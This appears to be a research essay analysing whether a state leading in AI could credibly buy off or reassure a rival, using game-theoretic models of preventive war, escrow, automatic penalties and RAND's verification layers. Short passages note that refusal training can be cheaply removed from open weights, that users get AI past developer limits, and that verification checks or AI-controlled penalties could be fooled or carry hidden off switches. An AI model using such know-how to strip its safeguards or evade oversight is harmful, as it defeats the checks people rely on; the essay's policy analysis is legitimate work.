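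That last simplification matters because governments act on what they believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing expert statements, polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and polls of Americans are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think. A moratorium requires both governments to take the risk seriously throughout.

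### What a shared risk does to the price

A rival that accepts payment to stop still faces the danger from the leading state's AI. If the leading state loses control of it, the rival suffers the disaster and never receives the payments still due. The rival may therefore ask for more money, depending on whether refusing the deal would make a disaster less likely.

In the base example with V = 200, suppose each side loses 100 in a disaster, in addition to the prize and any payment. Both sides agree about the risks and expect the payment to arrive if all goes well.

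| Risk of disaster with the deal | Risk of disaster if they fight | Rival's minimum | Leading state's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 | 50 |
| 10% | 10% | 18 | 51 |
| 10% | None | 33 | 22 |
| 5% | 15% | 4 | 78 |

A 10 per cent risk of disaster hardly affects the price if it is the same whether or not the two sides fight. But if fighting would remove the risk, for example by delaying the project until researchers could make it safe, the least the rival would accept rises from 20 to 33. The leading state would pay no more than 22, because it too would be better off avoiding the disaster, so there is no deal that both sides would accept.

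The opposite can happen if a deal ends a dangerous race. A leading state without competitors has more time to test its systems. If that cuts the risk from 15 to 5 per cent, the rival would accept as little as 4 to stop, because stopping also makes its own citizens safer.

The two governments may disagree about the danger. Suppose the rival thinks the deal carries a 10 per cent risk that fighting would avoid, while the leading state is sure that its AI is safe. The leading state would still pay up to 50 and the rival would accept anything above 33, so a deal is possible. But the rival now needs more trust, and the required q rises from 0.40 to 0.67, because the payment has to make up for a danger that the leading state does not recognise.

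Very large gains make this problem worse. At V = 2,000, a 10 per cent risk of disaster lowers the expected prize by 200, far more than the 30 saved by not fighting. If fighting would avoid that risk, both sides would do better to stop the project than to let it continue under a monopoly. They would do better still to delay it without fighting. The leading state can therefore reduce the payment the rival demands by developing its AI more slowly and carefully, as long as the rival can see this.

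Other countries would face the same danger. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but would share the risk from superintelligence. They argue that fairness entitles her to part of the benefits if things go well. A deal that paid only the strongest rival would expose her and most of the world to the risk without compensating them.

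## Why a promise made before the monopoly may not hold after it

A rival that gives up its AI programme has to trust the leading state to keep its word once nobody can force it to. Doubts about that need not come from a low opinion of the leading state. (The numerical examples in this section are illustrations, not estimates.)

*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its position, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

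Fearon argues that the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait because it feared that Iraq would gain enough control over oil to dictate terms, rather than because it expected Iraqi troops to reach America. A rival in an AI race could likewise fear the trade terms and borders that a state with a monopoly would impose on it.

### War between states that know everything

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that researchers had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. In most of their models, a state that knows exactly what its opponent will settle for would always rather concede it than fight. Powell thinks this does not fit the run-up to the Second World War. For much of the 1930s, British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims and made larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy him. As they became more certain, they concluded that they would rather fight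 than give him what he wanted.

Greater openness about AI would therefore remove only one cause of war, because a Chinese government that could inspect every American data centre might learn that its fears were justified.

Powell studies bargaining between states that have no secrets from each other. His explanation of war needs four conditions:

- The states divide benefits that arrive in every period, and neither can bind itself to a future division.
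- Either state can fight to secure an expected share of all the later benefits.
- Fighting destroys some of those benefits.
- The balance of power changes over time.

The rising state then has to buy off the state that is stronger today. It can hand over everything available now, but nobody will believe its promise that it will later accept less than it could get by fighting. If the most it can credibly offer is too little, the other state attacks while it still has the advantage.

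#### A two-period example

Suppose the state leading in AI has a 0.4 chance of winning a war in the first of two periods and a 0.95 chance in the second, when its new AI is ready. A prize of 1 is at stake in each period. Whoever wins a war keeps the prize in every remaining period, and fighting reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1. As in Fearon's model, the leading state sets the terms and the rival either accepts them or fights.

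By fighting now, the rival can expect 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.

If the rival waits, the leading state can give it at most all of the first prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rival would expect 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 from war, so it would settle for nothing rather than fight. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the rival, which is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

If the leading state's chance of winning rises only to 0.6, the rival can still expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a war in the second period. The leading state has to leave it at least that much, so peace can be worth up to 1.3 to the rival, which then has no reason to attack.

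| Leading state's later chance of winning | What the rival can get later | Most that peace can give the rival | Value to the rival of fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | The rival is indifferent |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | War |

When the chance rises to 0.95, the two sides are only 0.1 apart. If the leading state could bind itself to hand over 0.15 of the second prize, the rival would get 1.15 and the leading state would keep 0.85. In a war, the leading state could expect only 0.8, less its costs. Both would gain from the promise, but when the second period comes, the leading state has no reason to keep it.

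The rival has a similar problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second period unless it received 0.15, it would not need to attack in the first. But once the second period came, it would lose less by giving in than by fighting.

In this example, the leading state would also gain by limiting its own rise, because its rival would attack before letting it get a monopoly that brought it too close to certain victory. If the leading state kept its later chance of winning below 0.8, it could avoid the war and end up with about 0.9. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to limit its new strength or transfer some of it. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which gave those rivals less reason to attack preventively.

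#### Why speed matters

A slower shift gives the leading state more time to compensate its rival. A third period would add another prize of 1. If the leading state's chance of winning jumps from 0.4 to 0.95 after the first period and stays there, the rival expects 3 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.7 from fighting now and at most 1 from waiting.

Now suppose the leading state's chance of winning a war rises to 0.55 in the second period and 0.95 in the third. The rival could expect 2 × 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war in the second period, and the leading state could give it that much out of the second prize. Waiting is then worth up to 1.8 to the rival, so it does not attack, even though the leading state ends up just as strong.

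A leading state with savings could also close a gap of 0.1 by paying in advance. That becomes much harder if AI makes the later prize far larger than anything available today. If the second prize in the two-period example is 100 instead of 1, the rival expects 0.6 × 101 − 0.1 = 60.5 from fighting now. Under peace it gets 1 now and expects 0.05 × 100 − 0.1 = 4.9 later. The leading state would have to pay it another 54.6 in advance, which is more than fifty times the first prize.

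#### Powell's general condition

The two-period result depends partly on which state makes the demands in the second period. The example assumes that the leading state does, which seems likely given its 95 per cent chance of victory. If the rival could make them instead, and the leading state's losses from fighting would be 0.1, the rival could insist on 0.15 and would not need to attack.

Powell's general condition does not. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what the rising and declining states can each secure by fighting in period t. Let B be the total value of the benefits, and δ the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. Peace breaks down if

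δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

War follows when the rising state's gain in power in one period is larger than what the two states together save by not fighting.

Powell applies this to a version of Fearon's model that never ends and in which the declining state makes the offers. If the states are very patient, the condition becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. When war destroys a tenth of the benefits, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough. For a jump from 0.4 to 0.95, war would have to destroy more than about 35 per cent of the benefits before the rival preferred to wait.

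Fearon is cautious about how often this problem explains a war by itself. German leaders in 1914 feared that growing Russian power would let Russia push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Austria would have had no way to enforce the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this, combined with other causes such as private information, made Germany more willing to risk war. Fear of American AI could similarly make a crisis over something else more dangerous.

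### Other shifts that can break a deal

#### Striking first

Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell treats the decision not to strike first as a shift in power, because it gives the other side the chance to strike first.

Suppose each state wins 60 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 40 per cent if the other does. A division of the benefits can then remove both states' temptation to attack only if war would destroy at least a sixth of those benefits. A cyberweapon that works only once, and only by surprise, could create such an advantage for the state that attacks first. Fearon doubts that this advantage alone starts many wars, but it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

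#### Giving up a source of power

To be bought off, a rival must surrender chips, research or trained models, which give it part of its bargaining power. Powell discusses the same problem in territorial disputes, such as those over Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up a strategic position becomes weaker, and its opponent can then ask for more.

Fearon showed in a later model that a series of concessions need not end in war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. A rival could close one data centre at a time and be paid for each. The danger comes from a concession that changes the balance abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. For AI, this could be the step that leaves the rival unable to train a competitive model.

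The size of the jump needed to cause war depends on bargaining power. In Powell's version, if the state demanding concessions also sets the terms, a jump of any size can lead very patient states to war. If the other state sets the terms, the jump has to reach d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. When war destroys a tenth of the benefits, that is about 11 percentage points.

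#### Rivalry inside a government

Powell extends the argument to factions within a state. Suppose the faction in power keeps 80 per cent of the state's resources and has to leave the rest to its opponents. It has an even chance of staying in power if there is peace, but a 90 per cent chance if the state wins a war. The state would win 60 per cent of the time, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize.

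The state as a whole would accept 54 per cent of the prize to avoid war, and its foreign opponent would concede up to 64 per cent. But the faction in power would hold out for about 80 per cent, because a settlement leaves it more exposed at home. The two sides would therefore fail to reach a deal, even though both countries would gain from one. Leaders who expected that winning an AI race would secure their own position could reject a good buy-off for the same reason.

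#### Paying for deterrence for ever

War can also follow without any shift in power if keeping the peace costs too much. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of keeping the United States permanently ready to retaliate against the Soviet Union could lead to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. He apparently believed that deterrence would work but feared having to pay for it indefinitely.

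In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if fighting would destroy less than the two together spend on defence. For example, if one spent 4 per cent of their combined resources on defence in every period and the other spent 5 per cent, at least one would prefer a war that destroyed 8 per cent to continuing to spend 9 per cent between them. A leading state that had to watch its rivals' data centres indefinitely could face the same choice. Regular payments to a rival would add to the expense, unless they reduced the cost of watching it.

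### The signalling game

In Fearon's and Powell's models, every rising state takes what its new power allows. Patell and Guest consider a leading state that might not want to, and ask whether it could convince its rival that it would show restraint. To answer this, they adapt a game that Fearon designed to study threats.

The game has three stages:

1. Chance determines whether the leading state is restrained or aggressive. Only the leading state learns which it is, although both sides know the odds. The leading state then sends a signal by taking on a cost, m.
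2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends.
3. If there is no war, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage. It then either uses it to dominate the rival or leaves the rival alone.

Peace without domination is worth 0 to both sides. A preventive war gives each side −c. Domination gives an aggressive state V_D, a restrained state 0, and the rival −V_B, where V_B is greater than c. The payoffs below assume that the signal is a penalty the leading state incurs only if it dominates.

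| Outcome | Restrained leading state | Aggressive leading state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive war | −c | −c | −c |
| Domination | −m | V_D − m | −V_B |
| Peace without domination | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The condition that V_B is more than c rules out some important cases, such as one where a preventive war would bring nuclear retaliation as bad for the rival as being dominated. In that case the rival would never attack, so the leading state would not need to reassure it.

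### Costs that reveal nothing

Many signals consist of spending money or effort now, which Patell and Guest call sunk costs. The leading state might also commit to regular spending in future, which they call instalment costs. It incurs both kinds of cost whether or not it later dominates its rival.

Spending cannot show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state has more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war. Mobilising troops, by contrast, can show resolve because an irresolute state is more afraid of the war that may follow.

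Suppose a war would lose a state c = 10, and domination would gain an aggressive state V_D = 100. A restrained state would give up at most 10 to send a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive state would give up as much as 110, because it would avoid the same loss and also gain domination. An aggressive state would therefore be willing to send any signal that a restrained state would, and only an aggressive state would find it worthwhile to give up 50.

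Patell and Guest prove that this holds even if an aggressive state also fears leaving its advantage unused, for instance because its rival might later build powerful AI. A larger sunk cost does not help, because any sunk cost large enough to make the aggressive state prefer war also makes the restrained state prefer it.

This result applies only to spending as evidence of a state's intentions. Spending can still matter if it changes what the leading state can do or what it would lose later. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that voters may be angrier about a broken promise if their government has already spent heavily on it. The extra anger would be a penalty for breaking the promise.

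### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty for domination works differently, because a restrained state never expects to pay it. If V_D is 100 and the penalty is 60, an aggressive state can accept it, wait for its advantage, dominate the rival and still gain 40. The penalty removes the temptation only if

m ≥ V_D

With a penalty of 100 or more, an aggressive state gains nothing by dominating. Both types agree to the penalty at the start and leave the rival alone later. The rival still does not know which type it faces, but no longer needs to. A deposit that the leading state gets back only if it leaves the rival alone must also be at least 100.

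A penalty can also reveal the leading state's type, but only under unusual conditions. An aggressive state must consider an unused advantage so dangerous that it would rather fight a preventive war. The penalty must also be at least V_D + c, or 110 in the example. An aggressive state would then refuse the penalty and accept war, while a restrained one would agree to the penalty.

The condition m ≥ V_D is hard to meet because the gain from dominating everyone else could be enormous. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem: the penalty must still matter to a state after it has become much more powerful. Losing a reputation for honesty hurts a government that needs allies and trading partners more than one that can do without them. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if their own country seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest still expect some penalty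 to remain, because a country that could grow rich peacefully might not want to rule as a tyrant.

The game also assumes that the leading state is certain to suffer the penalty. If it has a 50 per cent chance of escaping, the penalty must be 200 to cancel a gain of 100, and if it has a 90 per cent chance, the penalty must be 1,000. A decisive advantage raises the gain from breaking a promise and may also help the leading state escape the penalty.

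A promise to keep paying a rival raises a slightly different problem. A state that stops an annual payment of 30 gains only the money it saves, so a fairly small penalty could be enough to deter it. But even a state with no wish to dominate anyone may want to save 30 a year. A rival could therefore believe that the leading state will never threaten its survival and still expect the payments to end.

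### When intentions change

The signalling game fixes the leading state's type at the start, but real governments change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. New leaders may be more aggressive than those who made the promise, and the same leaders may want different things once dominance is within reach. Officials have no experience of such power, so a rival may assume the worst about how they will use it.

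Suppose the leading state is restrained today but has a chance p of becoming aggressive before it gains its advantage. If the rival waits, it expects to lose pV_B. Fighting costs it c. The rival holds back only if

p ≤ c / V_B

With c = 10, it tolerates a chance of up to 10 per cent if V_B = 100, but only up to 1 per cent if V_B = 1,000. A government that sees domination as the end of its country might therefore attack over a danger that outsiders consider small.

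This limit assumes that a preventive war always works. If war has only an even chance of stopping the leading state, and a failed war leaves the danger unchanged, the limit doubles to 20 per cent in the first case. Since a strike on an AI programme might only delay it, a rival could reasonably tolerate more risk than the basic formula implies.

#### A gap in the argument

A penalty of at least V_D deters even an aggressive state, so if the leading state turns aggressive after accepting such a penalty, the change should not matter because it still gains nothing by dominating its rival. Patell and Guest present this change in intentions as a way for the penalty's protection to break down, but their argument that it could lead to domination is incomplete. The condition p ≤ c/V_B applies when the penalty is too small.

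A promise could fail if the gain from breaking it grows after the two sides agree on the penalty. A new government might value domination at 300 when the penalty is only 100, or the technology might turn out to be more powerful than expected. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the original penalty may no longer be enough when the advantage arrives, and suggest modeling the changing incentives directly.

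Suppose the leading state's future government has an 80 per cent chance of being restrained, a 15 per cent chance of valuing domination at 100, and a 5 per cent chance of valuing it at 300.

| Penalty | Chance of domination | Does the rival hold back if V_B = 100? | Does the rival hold back if V_B = 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | No | No |
| 100 | 5% | Yes | No |
| 300 | 0% | Yes | Yes |

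The rival is concerned about the chance that the leading state will eventually gain more from breaking its promise than it loses from the penalty. That chance is smaller than the chance that a more aggressive leader will take office. A larger penalty can make up for less stable intentions, but the leading state has to set it high enough to deter a future government, which will have a technology whose value nobody can yet measure.

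### How uncertainty helps

These results apply to a rival that is sure the leading state will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think real rivals will be unsure whether AI can bring such an advantage, whether the leading state will achieve it, and whether that state would use it to dominate them.

Suppose a rival puts the chance that domination is possible at 0.4. If it is possible, the rival sees a 0.5 chance that this state achieves it, and a 0.3 chance that it would then use it. The danger is

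0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06

or 6 per cent. With c = 10 and V_B = 100, this is below the 10 per cent limit, so the rival holds back without any penalty or signal. The leading state does not have to prove that it is harmless. It only has to keep the danger below the limit.

Uncertainty also makes peace easier in the two-period example. Suppose the leading state's probability of winning has a 20 per cent chance of jumping to 0.95 and otherwise stays at 0.4. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 to the rival, compared with 1.1 from fighting now. The rival would attack only if it thought the jump was more than 80 per cent likely.

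But the same doubts give much less protection when the rival has more to lose or the evidence becomes clearer:

| Domination is possible | This state achieves it | It would use it | Danger | Below the 10% limit? | Below the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6% | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 24% | No | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8% | Yes | No |

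Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it, which may make preventive war less likely. They add that states might still risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Policymakers' doubt could therefore stop protecting the leading state just when it most needed protection.

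Reassurance about intentions becomes more important at that point. If the first two chances both rise to 0.9, the leading state has to persuade its rival that the chance of aggression is no more than about 12 per cent to keep the danger at or below 10 per cent. Earlier, when those chances were 0.4 and 0.5, a 50 per cent chance of aggression would have met the same limit.

The rival's losses from attacking, c, may change as well. If the leading state's growing strength raised c from 10 to 30, the rival would tolerate a danger of up to 30 per cent instead of 10 per cent. An attack is most likely if the rival becomes convinced of the danger while it would still lose relatively little by going to war. A leading state that announces its breakthrough before it can defend itself would create that situation.

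Patell and Guest also point out that a rival may expect the advantage to be temporary. The rival might catch up in AI or gain some other source of strength, so the leading state's restraint would have to last only until then. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the leading state turns aggressive, the total chance is just under 10 per cent over 5 years but about 33 per cent over 20. A rival willing to accept a total risk of 10 per cent could therefore tolerate a five-year lead. But a monopoly is meant to prevent the rival from catching up, so a leading state that wants a permanent one cannot offer this reassurance.

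## Ways to make promises of sharing or disarmament credible

A leading state can promise its rival a share of what the monopoly brings, such as income or access to AI services. It can also promise to give up a capability, such as weapons that could disarm the rival, or even the monopoly itself. (The numerical examples in this section are illustrations, not estimates.)

The rival can easily tell whether the leading state is keeping a promise to share, because it would notice at once if payments stopped or its hospitals lost access to the leading state's AI. Checking that a state has given up a capability is much harder. A government can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy, or retrain a harmless model to be dangerous after they leave. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The leading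 state would therefore have to show that a model was safe when inspectors examined it and that nobody has changed it since.

A promise of disarmament is harder to check than a promise to share, and it also matters more to the rival. The rival could lose its independence if a promise of disarmament is broken, whereas a broken promise to share would leave it poorer.

### Payment in advance and by instalments

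Money that the rival already has requires no trust. In the base example with V = 2,000, the rival needs at least 380 to give up its programme, and the leading state would pay at most 410. If the leading state pays an amount a now and promises the rest for later, the rival must believe the promise with a probability of at least

q = (380 − a) / (410 − a)

| Paid in advance | Lowest q that allows a deal |
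|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.73 |
| 350 | 0.50 |
| 380 | 0 |

Even with an advance of 300, the rival would need to be 73 per cent sure of receiving the rest. Large advances also shift risk to the leading state, since the rival may keep the money and secretly continue its programme.

The two sides can reduce both risks by exchanging in steps. Suppose the leading state agrees to buy all the rival's advanced chips for 400, paying 40 for each tenth. If it stops after six payments, the rival has 240 and still owns 40 per cent of its chips.

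As with territorial concessions, the dangerous step is the one that abruptly changes the balance of power. If the rival needs half its chips to train a competitive model, the sixth step removes it from the race, and the leading state has little reason to make the last four payments. The rival should therefore demand those payments before it takes the sixth step. By then it has received 200, so it would be asking for the other 200 in advance.

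A state with a monopoly could also reduce the value of what it has promised. It could print more of the currency it pays in, or freeze money that the rival keeps in its banks. Gold, food stocks and power stations on the rival's own territory are safer forms of payment, although a state that can defeat the rival's army could take those too.

### Assets in escrow

In an escrow, an independent third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner keeps to an agreement. Since a penalty deters only if it exceeds the gain from breaking the promise, the deposit would have to be very large. Patell and Guest also warn that if the leading state gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it could behave well until then and attack the next day. They suggest delaying the return until well after the leading state's AI reaches an agreed level, which would give the rival time to negotiate or catch up.

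Another solution is to deposit something that the owner can keep using while another party holds it. The leading state could indefinitely house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and train and run its models on them remotely. If the leading state attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

A fixed deposit also matters less to the leading state as its economy grows. A deposit of 50 is 5 per cent of an economy of 1,000 but only 0.5 per cent once AI has raised output to 10,000. The leading state could increase the deposit as its economy grows, or deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government that wanted to dominate the world might accept losing them.

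An aggressive leading state could take its deposit back by force. But the host could threaten to destroy the deposit as soon as an attack began. The leading state would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

Another weakness of keeping chips abroad is that the leading state would still have its models and its other chips at home. If 40 per cent of its computing power were abroad, losing it would matter in a long conflict, but much less if AI had already designed a weapon that could win within a week.

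Choosing a host is also difficult. A country that depends on American chips and export licences may not be willing to punish the United States. American rules already reach far beyond American territory. For example, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes a November 2026 rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. The rival would be the most willing to punish a breach, but it might seize the chips for its own programme even if no breach had occurred.

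### Joint projects and shared control

If the two states build advanced AI together, neither has to trust the other to share after winning. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib (2025) for the major powers to develop frontier AI jointly. The idea resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control.

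Voting rules could protect the weaker partner in a joint project. Suppose the leading state has 70 per cent of the votes and the rival 30 per cent, and any decision to train a larger model or put one to military use needs 75 per cent. The rival could then block either decision. The rival's engineers would also see what the project was building, which would make it harder to change the project's purpose secretly.

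Votes in a joint project restrain a state only if it cannot use the machines without the other state's consent. If the data centres are on the leading state's territory, it can expel the foreign staff and keep running them. Dividing the project between the two countries, so that neither half works alone, would delay a takeover until one side copied the weights or rebuilt the missing part. The rival's best protection may be what its engineers learn from the project, because they could use it to restart a national programme. But by sharing that knowledge, the leading state would give up part of its lead.

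Forethought also suggests that the two powers gradually combine functions they now carry out separately. Early members of the European Union did this with trade policy and competition regulation, and some later adopted a common currency. One aim was to make war between them less thinkable by making them depend on each other. The precedent is weaker for AI because none of these countries expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage over the others within a few years.

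More ambitiously, both states could build an impartial military force, commanded by AI systems and strong enough to enforce the deal. In the past, a force that powerful would have been worth capturing, since whoever controlled it could rule everyone else. Forethought thinks AI commanders could reduce the risk of capture if the two states designed them together and could check that nobody had tampered with them. That would require much better ways to verify how AI systems will behave than anyone has now.

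### Weapons that work only in defence

A leading state could try to build weapons that protect it but cannot be used to attack its rival. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", an idea K. Eric Drexler described in 1987. Such a weapon might have a short range, operate only within a set area, or fire only after its sensors detect an attack.

The locks on nuclear weapons, which prevent anyone from firing without authorisation, are a partial precedent for an active shield. But the locks restrain individual officers, whereas a shield has to restrain the government that owns it. Even imperfect restraint would give the rival less reason to attack, if the weapons would probably succeed in defence and fail in a first strike.

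The main technical problem is defining aggression in terms a machine can recognise. The owner could feed the sensors false information, remove the limits, or build ordinary weapons elsewhere.

Even if a national missile shield worked exactly as promised and stopped every incoming missile, its owner could use other weapons to strike first without fearing retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles for this reason. A coastal defence that can only sink an invading fleet would therefore reassure a nuclear-armed rival much more than a missile shield. Forethought cites the treaty as evidence that two powers may both prefer to stay vulnerable, and suggests that each could similarly leave the other a way to disable its AI.

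### Automatic penalties

The leading state could install a system that destroys or locks key national assets if it detects that the state has struck first. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation. Forethought describes a version controlled by AI, which would carry out the terms even against the interests of the state that built it. The AI could match its response to the severity of the breach, for example by shutting down a tenth of the state's data centres after a small violation.

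A rival could also put its retaliation under AI control. Its threat would then remain believable even when its human leaders would rather give in. That would address the problem in the two-period example, where the rival could not commit to fighting later.

Both devices have to work even against the most capable AI in the world. The state that installs a penalty on itself could build in a hidden off switch, and its rival would need to inspect the whole system to find the switch. The leading state might also discover a way around the device that neither side knew about when they agreed to use the device.

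Accidents are another serious problem. Suppose the penalty would cause the leading state a loss of 1,000 units, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the system triggers it by mistake. The expected loss is 10 units a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 years is about 18 per cent. A larger penalty would deter a more aggressive government but would make every mistake more harmful.

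Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely today to give up so much control over its own security, and they find it far from obvious that it should. They present escrow, active shields and automatic degradation as options if preventive war becomes a pressing danger.

### AI that refuses to attack other states

The leading state could require its AI developers to include respect for other countries' sovereignty in their model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want an AI system to behave. Patell and Guest note that the United States has already pledged such respect in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué. A model that followed such a specification would refuse to help a military planner overthrow a foreign government.

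This would be a strong guarantee if all powerful models obeyed and nobody could change them. But users can still get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and the state that owns the weights can retrain a model or keep an unrestricted copy.

A state could also divide an attack into tasks that look harmless. A model that refuses to plan a strike might still help improve a sensor, a battery or a guidance system, which engineers could then combine into a weapon. Banning all such research would block much of the civilian science that makes AI valuable.

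The promise also has to hold for the next generation of models, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. In principle, each model could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same restriction. Patell and Guest consider this extremely difficult and also dangerous. Developers need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and the same technique could make bad principles permanent.

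Restrictions built into hardware would be harder to remove than a line in a specification. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would use devices on or near AI chips to enforce limits on what the chips can do. The technology may need several more years of development.

Weaker versions could still be useful evidence of intentions. The government could publish any change to the specification, audit every removal of a restriction and allow only a few officials to use unrestricted models. An aggressive leader could override these procedures, but more people would know about it.

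### Legal limits on the executive

A leading state could require its legislature to approve any first strike, so that one leader could not break the promise alone. Such a rule would have to close many gaps, as American law shows.

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to approve a war, but presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to report such operations within 48 hours and to end them within 60 days unless Congress authorises them to continue. The executive branch argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under that law, and that its 2018 strikes in Syria were not a war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration took a similar position on its 2025 strikes against Iran's nuclear programme.

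A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a significant armed conflict. It defined one as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. Patell and Guest observe that a first strike with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

Oversight of covert action also has gaps. The president normally has to inform the congressional intelligence committees before covert action begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members of Congress. The president can extend that secrecy after 180 days, and can sometimes give no advance notice. Patell and Guest suggest tightening these exceptions and ending the most restrictive form of secrecy for weapons derived from AI.

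Such laws would force a president either to persuade more people or to break the law openly. They would not protect the rival if Congress also wanted domination, or if a later Congress repealed them. They could even alarm the rival, because a government that suddenly writes rules for AI-derived weapons may seem close to having such weapons.

Patell and Guest think no single measure is likely to be enough, but that several together may be. If the leading state had an even chance of defeating each of three independent measures, it would have only a 12.5 per cent chance of defeating all three. However, AI good enough to defeat one measure may well defeat the others, so the real protection could be much weaker.

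### What verification has to prove

Most of these devices need someone to establish whether the leading state has kept its promise. In a buy-off, the leading state also has to know whether its rival has really stopped. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, break the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

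- The state trained its declared models, and produced their outputs, in the way it says it did.
- The declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as a low score on a test of dangerous abilities.
- The state has accounted for all the computing done in its known AI data centres.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of AI chips, that could break the agreement.

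The claim that there is no secret project matters most for a promise of disarmament, because one such project could make everything else irrelevant. It is also the hardest claim to prove. Inspectors can attach a meter to a data centre they know about, but finding one building empty doesn't rule out a data centre somewhere else.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could, when fully developed, provide largely independent evidence that a state is complying.

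| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Specially designed code might fool the checks |
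| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report violations | Those who know may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. A state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In February 2026 Patell and Guest still described the technology for checking what known AI systems can do as relatively nascent. They added that a search for secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States, which the US government could find intrusive.

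Several layers of verification could reassure a rival much more than one. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the leading state has a secret project, and one layer would detect such a project 80 per cent of the time. If that layer finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.2 per cent. If a second, equally good layer also finds nothing, it falls to about 0.4 per cent. A rival that would tolerate no more than a 1 per cent chance of domination would want both. If the same deception could defeat both layers, though, the second would leave the chance at about 2.2 per cent.

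Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. That is reasonable while the most advanced systems need far more. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today and better algorithms halved the number every year, it would need only about 3,000 after five years, which would be much easier to hide. Running a stolen or saved model could take even fewer chips.

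A state can also pass inspection under a rule that fails to remove the danger. It might keep every training run below an agreed size and still develop a decisive weapon with a smaller model. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rules to separate research. They also warn that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power, and they recommend limiting what inspectors can collect.

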